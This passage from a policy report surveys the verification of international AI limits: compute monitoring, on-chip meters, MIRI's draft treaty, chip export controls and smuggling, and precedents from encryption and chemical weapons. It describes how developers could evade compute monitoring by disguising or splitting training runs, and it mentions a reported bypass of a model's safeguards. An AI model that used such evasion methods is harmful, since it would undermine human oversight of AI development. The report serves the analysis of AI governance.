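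Readings from inside a data centre are more informative because training produces a distinctive pattern of power use, processor activity and network traffic. Classifiers have recognised this pattern with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises training as something else.

Network traffic is a useful clue to large training runs because chips that train a model together normally exchange huge amounts of data. This may not last, because startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. In one such project, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A developer could also split a run among several cloud providers to keep each part below a reporting limit, as money launderers do with bank deposits. It's unclear whether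 such methods can keep up with the frontier, but a limit well below it would be vulnerable to them sooner.

### Meters inside the chip

A meter on the chip would avoid some of this guesswork by counting operations directly. James Petrie's design, one of three proposed, would spread about 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each controlling an essential function. Each block would count down a usage allowance and stop working when the allowance ran out, unless it received a new cryptographic licence. With up to 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up at most about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

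Petrie and colleagues have also proposed a separate "guarantee processor", which would sit with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor everything going in and out. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but if it fails, the whole system fails. The cheapest approach would adapt performance counters that H100s already have, but engineers designed those for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware.

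Inspectors could also check a training run after the fact. In "proof of learning", the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data came next. An inspector picks a segment, repeats the training from one saved point, and checks whether the result matches the next saved point. To fake the record, a developer would have to produce a series of weights that really do follow from one another. Current versions rely on rules of thumb, and no one has proved that they can't be cheated.

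*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends that these devices meet the same standard as IAEA seals, which is that tampering should leave evidence an inspector can find later. They don't have to be unbreakable, because although a well-equipped state laboratory could cut open a chip and rewire it with an ion beam, doing this to thousands of chips would be prohibitively expensive. A backdoor inserted during design or manufacturing would be a more serious threat because it would affect every chip in a production run.

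### A draft agreement with compute limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, and it has worked out in detail what a treaty might require. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes halting progress towards such systems, potentially for decades, while people keep using existing models. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls the text an example of such an agreement, and the drafters describe the numbers in the text as guesses.

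The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP requires advance notice, inspector access to all code and data, and written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no approval. The ban would have applied to some well-known models of 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, which used roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Further training of existing models has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them openly. Nobody can stop people from using the openly released models, but the limit might prevent large improvements to them. Routine adaptation would remain possible because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, so fine-tuning a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would usually stay within the limit.

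Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is far below the size of cluster that outsiders can find. Scher and colleagues think sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably locate those with around 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. For small clusters they rely on national authorities, who can check sales records, interview technicians and require owners to register. These checks are a reasonable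 way to catch a private company, but they are much weaker against a government hiding its own project. Scher and colleagues admit that monitoring declared chips alone may not give enough assurance.

The proposal relies on challenge inspections, in which a government must open a suspected site within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 a year. But every inspection needs consensus on the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other could treat the refusal as a warning and would still have its intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, but it would not have inspected the site.

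### How many chips a limit allows

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second, or roughly 10^15. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, one chip does:

*989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP*

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 32,500 chips for 90 days, and one of 10^24 FLOP would need about 325. Intelligence services could probably find the larger cluster, but the smaller one would already be difficult to find.

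These numbers assume that the developer uses today's algorithms. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and Scher and colleagues use the same rate. If it continues, the number of chips needed to match today's results in 90 days shrinks quickly:

| Years of progress | H100s to match a 10^26 run today | H100s to match a 10^24 run today |
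|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,500 | 325 |
| 1 | 10,800 | 108 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 36 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 12 |
| 4 | 400 | 4 |
| 5 | 130 | 1 or 2 |

Within three years, a developer could use a cluster too small to require registration to train a model equivalent to one trained today at the 10^24 ban threshold. After a little more than four years, training an equivalent model would take a hundredth of the compute. A model equivalent to one from a 10^26 run today would then fall below the ban threshold, and one equivalent to a model from a 10^24 run today would need no approval.

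The rate is an average, and progress can come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in compute alone. Another jump of that size would bring nearly two years of the progress shown in the table at once, perhaps with little warning.

Regulators who only want to identify the leading models have to raise their compute threshold over time, because frontier training runs keep growing. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and Erben and colleagues have recommended raising that to 10^26 for this reason. A threshold meant to block a fixed level of capability has to fall over time instead. Governments could easily confuse the two kinds of threshold, since both are measured in FLOP.

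The MIRI draft lets its technical body lower the limits, and in an emergency the director could lower them immediately for 30 days. But repeatedly lowering the limits would eventually require monitoring consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They therefore propose to stop technical improvements by restricting research into more efficient training, better AI chips and methods for training across scattered sites.

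That moves much of the verification from machines to people. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They cite a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. But this part of the plan depends on controlling ideas, which are harder to inspect than chips, and the drafters accept that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could escape notice.

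The draft also concentrates on training, based on a judgment in August 2025 that running existing models wouldn't substantially advance superintelligence. That judgment looks weaker now that leading laboratories use AI for a growing share of their research. To cover this research, inspectors would have to check what existing models were working on, which is harder than checking whether anyone was training a new one.

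### Transparency and secrecy

Governments might not let inspectors in even if the inspectors had perfect instruments. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that an arms control agreement has to reveal enough for each side to detect cheating, but not so much that inspection does more harm than the agreement does good.

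Two features of a technology affect this trade-off. The first is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, because inspectors need closer access when the two look alike. The second is how widely armies and businesses use it, because each inspection of a widely used technology exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

Nuclear technology is hard to sort into peaceful and military uses, but it is fairly isolated from other technology, so an inspector can examine a power station closely and learn very little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Ships are everywhere, but a battleship doesn't look like a cargo vessel, so rivals can count warships from a distance. AI is both hard to sort and widespread, and checking it closely could expose algorithms, training data and military plans. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where any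 inspection thorough enough to be useful would reveal too much to be acceptable.

The features that make a limit easy or hard to verify can change. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of ballistic missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the 1970s, military missiles were in hardened underground silos while space rockets still stood on open launch pads. The two countries could tell them apart by satellite, and they agreed on limits without inspections on the ground.

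Vaynman and Volpe want governments to create a similar difference deliberately. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry verifiable watermarks or run on separate hardware. Members would gain access to technology and markets. They concede that this could work only if cheating gave nobody a large, rapid advantage. A country that expects superintelligence soon would probably doubt that this condition holds. Marking military systems would also do little about a dangerous system built by a civilian company.

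### The case for verification

Supporters of compute limits can answer that they don't need to separate military AI from civilian AI. The MIRI draft restricts training by its size, regardless of who does it or why. Inspectors would mainly have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). With 2025 algorithms that was comparatively easy, because training needed far more bandwidth between chips. An inspectorate could even require cables that are fast enough for inference but too slow for large-scale training. This is a good reply to the problem of telling uses apart, but the data centres being inspected would still hold secrets.

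On secrecy, supporters point out that inspectors have often worked with limited access. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed them to watch the perimeter of a former missile factory for 13 years. They weighed large vehicles coming out and sometimes X-rayed them, but did not enter the plant. AI inspectors could similarly measure a data centre's power, heat and network traffic from outside. For closer checks, some chips can already certify facts about a computation without revealing the model or the data. The systems that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* examined could do this for single chips but not yet for the large groups that train frontier models. Until they can, another option is to rerun samples of the training on a cluster that both sides trust.

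The MIRI draft, however, requires more than this. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would see the code and data and could obtain the finished model, and the technical body would share everything it learned with both the US and Chinese governments. The runs might contain few algorithmic secrets, since they would be modest in size and could use only approved methods, and the draft forbids inspectors to take data away. But the training data could still be sensitive, and Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to reject this kind of exposure.

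*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mauricio Baker, who is more hopeful. He argues that with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty would be no harder than the verification problems already managed in nuclear arms control. Part of his case is that the methods support one another. A government hiding a large cluster would have to falsify the chip registry, disguise the electricity use and keep the staff quiet, and one mistake could expose it. The argument is strongest for clusters of tens of thousands of chips, since a cluster of 36 would leave much less to detect.

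The preparation would also have to start soon. On-chip metering needs an estimated 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough of the world's chips have it. Work begun now would finish between 2032 and 2034. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that the concentration of chipmaking, which gives governments the leverage to require such meters, could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. Registries and physical inspections could begin much earlier, while the clusters that matter most are still large enough to find.

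## Export controls on chips and models

Export controls don't need the buyer's consent, whereas inspectors can enter only the countries that admit them. A government lists sensitive goods, and companies need a licence to sell them abroad. Refusing a licence achieves little if the buyer can get the goods from another country, so supplier countries have formed groups to coordinate their controls.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began when seven countries met in London after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The group now has 48 members and keeps two lists. One covers equipment designed for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants, which members generally sell only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The other covers dual-use goods such as precision machine tools. A member that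 refuses to license a dual-use sale notifies the rest, and the guidelines ask them not to approve essentially the same sale without first consulting that member. This makes it harder for a buyer to get the goods by asking one member after another.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, with 42 members, applies a looser version of the same idea to conventional arms and dual-use technology. It replaced CoCom, a Cold War committee in which any member could veto another's sale to the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar members exchange information about the licenses they refuse, but each government makes its own licensing decisions.

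Clubs like these work while suppliers are few and broadly agree. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group because it didn't want more nuclear powers either. Such clubs weaken when someone outside them learns to make the goods. By 2003, the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan was ordering centrifuge parts for Libya from a factory in Malaysia, which wasn't a member. Kahn and Horowitz argue in AI Frontiers that export controls also give buyers who can't get a product a reason to develop a substitute. In their view, controls on a general-purpose technology delay its spread, and governments have to decide how to use that time.

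### The American chip rules

Advanced chips look well suited to a supplier club because one company (Nvidia) dominates their design, another dominates their manufacture, and a third is the only maker of the essential machines. But Wassenaar works by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block new controls. The United States therefore imposed its own controls on sales to China in October 2022, then persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking equipment. It also claims authority over many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan.

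American officials rate a chip by its "total processing performance", which is roughly its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16). The newer H200 has the same score but more memory. Until January 2026, officials presumed they would deny licenses to export such chips to China. They now review applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory speeds under a set limit.

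The Commerce Department's notice in the Federal Register (2026) sets conditions on chip exports to China. Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold to American customers, and exports may not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen its own customers. Some of these conditions protect American supply more than they prevent misuse.

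Other rules depend on where a company is headquartered. Since November 2023, a firm headquartered in China has needed a licence for advanced chips even if it installs them in another country (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). But a Chinese firm could still avoid this rule by renting chips that someone else owned. The Commerce Department began examining these rentals after the release of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

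The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence when a supplier knows that chips will go to a data centre that rents "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion.

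| Transaction | American rule |
|---|---|
| H200-class chips to China | Case-by-case review, with conditions |
| More powerful chips to China | Presumption of refusal |
| Advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered firm elsewhere | Licence needed, with a presumption of refusal |
| Advanced chips to a data centre renting large amounts of compute to Chinese firms | Licence needed, case-by-case review |
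| Advanced chips to the five diversion-risk countries | Licence needed, except for qualifying American-owned companies |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Those chips would perform about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. At that rate, a data centre just below the threshold could supply enough compute for a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about five months. The rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, which should stop an operator from avoiding the threshold by dividing a large cluster on paper. It exempts the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts.

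Existing data centres above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days to keep serving Chinese customers. A supplier has to find out who ultimately owns its customer's customers, but it has a commercial incentive not to check thoroughly.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed affair

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of chips being diverted to China, and noted that one of the company's new systems weighed nearly two tonnes. Much then came out about one Nvidia customer, Megaspeed. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled", according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

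Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, including Alibaba, which was generally legal at the time. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and that reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees.

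The evidence about the chips is incomplete. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 of them between 2023 and November 2025, worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia audited the company at the government's request in late 2025, it found about 86,000 and couldn't find the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

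Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia was checking on one of its own large customers, so it had a stake in the answer that a nuclear inspector would not have had.

Stopping the supply was also difficult. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but shipments reportedly continued (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell to them without a licence (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). The listing may still leave a loophole for less powerful chips (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). Prosecutors have since alleged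 an elaborate scheme to evade the controls (Chastain, 2026, *DOJ Targets Alleged NVIDIA Chip Pipeline to China Involving Megaspeed*).

In other cases too, a little-known company orders far more chips than its business seems to need. Grunewald describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. A basic check on electricity supply would have raised doubts about the order.

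Estimates of the total are larger and less certain. Two people who know Alice Huang said she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, though some of these may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China legally since the US government allowed their sale in December 2025.

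Renting chips may matter as much as smuggling them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a forecast, reported by the South China Morning Post, that China's remote access to foreign computing will equal 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The November rule could make the second figure much too high. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If he is right, the controls have let through a large amount of compute, but better enforcement could still cut China's supply substantially.

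### A large gap in compute and a small one in models

Even with these leaks, Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study from the research group Epoch AI, examines one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling equipment in satellite photographs to work out how much power the buildings could use, then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were inside.

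Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028, still only about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

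Comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between two countries, and it leaves out the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, which on the forecast above amount to about twelve Horingers. But Huawei's expected production also suggests a large gap. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia.

One reason Huawei's output trails Nvidia's is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei might have trailed Nvidia without export controls, so the whole gap can't be attributed to them. But the controls keep Huawei from using the best factories and machines, and China has plenty of electricity, so a gap this large is hard to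 explain without the controls.

The gap in models is much smaller. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) places China "at the frontier of the global model race" and cites two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) attributes the small gap to smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation from American models. He reports that Washington and the American laboratories moved to block all three in November 2026.

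The next year or two will therefore test the policy. If Chinese models stayed close mainly because of those sources, they should fall further behind as the sources shrink. If better algorithms were a larger reason, the new rules will have less effect and will also push more customers towards Huawei. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese-made chips as already running popular models and beginning to train them.

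Chip controls can reduce the number of research experiments by limiting compute, but they do little about a model that a developer has already published. Restricting the model itself would mean controlling software, which the United States has tried before.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law classed strong encryption software as a munition because it could keep foreign communications secret from American intelligence. Software companies therefore sold versions with weaker encryption abroad. In the mid-1990s, the American edition of the Netscape web browser used 128-bit keys, while the export edition used 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so 40 bits allow about a trillion keys and 128 bits allow more than 10^38.

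A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, which soon became too few to protect a message. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a message protected by export-grade encryption, using idle computers. In 1997 a Berkeley student broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The limit on key length was clear, but as computers got faster, a key of that length gave less protection.

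Meanwhile, strong encryption was already available abroad. Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies quickly spread over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case without charging him. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, because the government did not treat printed books as munitions. Anyone overseas could scan the pages and rebuild the software. The State Department had made the same distinction in 1994, when it allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* but not of a disk containing code printed in it.

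Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wanted to publish an encryption method, challenged the rules in court in 1995. He argued that source code was speech and that the government couldn't require a licence to publish it. A district court and then an appeals panel agreed with him, but the appeals court withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case. Before it could do so, the government changed the rules. From January 2000, companies could export mass-market encryption of any strength after a technical review, and developers could publish source code as long as they notified the government.

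The controls did have some effect. Most people use whatever security comes with their software, so for several years many foreign users had weak encryption, which presumably helped American intelligence. But the weakness outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make modern browsers and websites use the old export-grade keys, which many servers still accepted.

Vermeer concludes from his historical cases that controls on nonphysical assets are often necessary but not sufficient, and that effective regimes concentrate on physical ones. But an unreleased frontier model is easier to control than encryption was, because a competent programmer with a textbook could write a strong encryption program. The encryption controls of the 1990s are a closer guide to what happens after a developer publishes a model's weights.

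### The 2013 rule on intrusion software

A later attempt to control software had more sympathetic aims. Companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists, and in December 2013 the Wassenaar members added "intrusion software" to their list. They tried to draft the entry carefully. It covered the systems used to create, deliver and control the spyware, and the technology for developing it, but not the spyware on a victim's device.

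Security researchers do much of the same work as spyware makers. To show that a flaw is serious, a researcher often writes code that exploits it and sends that code to the software's maker, who may be in another country. When the Commerce Department proposed an American version of the rule in 2015, researchers and companies objected that they would need licences to send such code abroad. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands. The department withdrew the proposal and went back to Wassenaar's members, who added exemptions in 2017 for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule took effect in 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

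The drafters mistakenly defined the software by what it does, because attackers and defenders need software that does the same thing. A rule against AI models that can find security flaws would have the same problem. An eight-year delay would also do more harm with AI, because several generations of models can appear in that time.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The United States tried a much faster method in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to provide its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any "foreign person". *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury Secretary about it. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details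 of the security concern.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. A factory can apply this rule by checking its employees' papers, but an online service doesn't normally know its users' nationalities. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

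Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, in a notice that Willison (2026) reproduced.

This was very effective enforcement. A single letter to Anthropic removed two of the world's most capable models from service within hours, which no chip rule could do. It worked because Anthropic kept the weights on computers it controlled and customers only sent requests. If Anthropic had published the weights, the letter could have closed the download page but not recalled copies already downloaded.

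Export controls give governments the most power over the models that are already easiest to supervise. The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, suspend an account or quickly improve a safeguard, but nobody can do this for an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. If governments use this power often or unpredictably, customers may turn to downloadable models, including Chinese ones beyond the reach of American law, because nobody can switch them off.

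The legal basis is also uncertain. When a foreigner sends a prompt to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, according to a *Harvard Law Review* analysis that Rasser cites. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, and Rasser thinks a reasonable observer could suspect that personal animosity played a part. He argues that whatever the motive, and even if the security concern was sound, there was no trusted process for testing it or for choosing a remedy short of a shutdown.

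Standing rules haven't filled this gap. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security created a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, as part of a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced. The rule of November 2026 repealed the control. The American export list now has detailed entries for the chips used to train frontier models, but no longer has one specifically for the models' weights.

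## Chemical and biological weapons bans

Export controls work from lists of goods, and somebody can usually make a new product that the lists don't cover. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) also has lists, but its ban extends beyond them because it depends on a chemical's intended use. It entered into force in 1997 and has 193 members. Chemistry, like AI, is a general technology that private companies use for ordinary business, so the convention is a natural place to look for a way to forbid harmful uses of AI without forbidding AI itself.

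### A ban defined by purpose

Under the convention, toxic chemicals and their ingredients count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't rely on toxicity (such as rocket fuel), and law enforcement. Chlorine is therefore legal for treating water but counts as a chemical weapon when used in a bomb. Police may use tear gas against rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare.

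Since anyone can claim a good purpose, the definition also requires the types and quantities of chemicals to be consistent with that purpose. A laboratory that says it tests gas masks can plausibly hold a few grams of nerve agent, but not a tonne. Inspectors can therefore use the amount as evidence of intention.

Unlike the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets no member keep its weapons. Every member had to declare and destroy its stocks. Members must also pass criminal laws that apply the ban to people and companies on their territory and to their own citizens abroad. In return, they get help with peaceful uses of chemistry and can still buy some chemicals that members may not sell to non-members.

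### Inspecting private factories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks compliance with the ban. It sorts the chemicals it monitors into three "schedules", according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. The *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The schedules determine where inspectors look, so the ban can be very broad while the inspections stay manageable.

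The rules for routine inspections below come from the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for British firms:

| Category | Example | Yearly amount above which inspectors may visit | Minimum notice | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, a nerve agent | Any declared production facility | 24 hours | No limit |
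| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial use | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a weapon in the First World War | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Acetone, a solvent | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

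Companies have to declare their activities well before they reach the inspection thresholds. The declaration thresholds are a tenth of the inspection thresholds for Schedule 2 chemicals (UK government guidance, 2025) and 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals (UK government, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2025).

A routine inspection team usually has two to four inspectors. They tour the production areas, laboratories and warehouses, and often ask to see the waste plant and the first-aid room. Then they go through the company's records and calculate a mass balance, much as nuclear inspectors do, to check that what the site made or bought equals what it used, sold, threw away or still holds. Occasionally they also test samples, which the site's staff collect while the inspectors watch.

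The company can protect its trade secrets through "managed access". Staff may cover equipment, log off computers and remove unrelated papers. They may also let the inspectors pick one building or filing cabinet at random instead of seeing everything. Before the inspectors leave, British officials make sure that the inspectors' hard drives have been wiped. But a company that hides too much invites suspicion. If the inspectors can't complete the mass balance, they may record an "uncertainty", which reflects badly on the whole country, and the company may face prosecution under British law.

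This works partly because inspectors want to know how much of a substance there is and whether anyone is making nerve agents, and they mostly don't need a chemical company's most valuable secrets, such as its recipes and customers' terms, to find out. Protecting secrets during an inspection would be harder at an AI company, where the training methods that inspectors might want to check can be the main commercial secret.

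The convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, at 12 hours' notice. The accused government can't refuse, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies written to inform AI agreements. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if a three-quarters majority, or 31 members, votes to do so within 12 hours. Under MIRI's draft AI treaty, by contrast, a single objection on its council would block an inspection.

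No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though British officials have practised for one. A government that made an accusation might have to reveal its intelligence, and it might face a demand for an inspection in return. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused would look innocent. An AI treaty could include the same procedure, and governments might still be afraid to use it.

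### What the chemical ban achieved

In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of their declared stockpiles. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The United States needed several extensions and finished about 16 years after the original deadline. Even so, governments destroyed an entire class of declared weapons under international supervision, which the nuclear regime has never come close to doing.

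But the total covers only what governments chose to declare. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes. Its forces kept using chemical weapons. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 but could do little more by itself, and Russia protected Syria from punishment by the UN Security Council. Under the convention, no state can be deprived of its membership, although Wasil writes that the OPCW can remove a member.

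Inspectors had doubted Syria's chemical weapons declaration for years but got wide access only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. More than 100 locations may have been involved in the weapons programme, and OPCW staff had visited 20 of them by spring 2026 (OPCW, 2026). In January the new authorities handed over 34 boxes of documents. In August OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). The OPCW had by then restored Syria's rights (Eyon, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*, 2026).

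Russia's case is different because the OPCW certified in September 2017 that the country had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the Soviet Union developed. They survived, but a local woman who came into contact with the discarded poison died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

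Novichok agents weren't on the schedules at the time. The general purpose criterion already made it illegal to use one to kill, so the ban itself needed no change, but companies and governments had no specific duty to declare the agents. Members approved changes to Schedule 1 to cover them on 27 November 2019 (OPCW, *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections*, 2020), 20 months after the attack. Even with better lists, a system designed to detect kilograms and tonnes is unlikely to find the tiny amount of poison an assassin needs.

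The war in Ukraine has also tested the purpose rule. In 2024 the US government concluded that Russia had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons. According to Wasil and colleagues, the OPCW called the evidence it had at the time "insufficiently substantiated" and did not open an investigation. It later found tear gas in samples from the front line. A laboratory can identify tear gas, but police may lawfully use it, so investigators also have to establish who released it, where and why.

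### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. Like the chemical weapons ban, it depends on purpose, so members may keep dangerous microbes for medical, protective and other peaceful work. But it has no inspectors and no formal way of verifying compliance.

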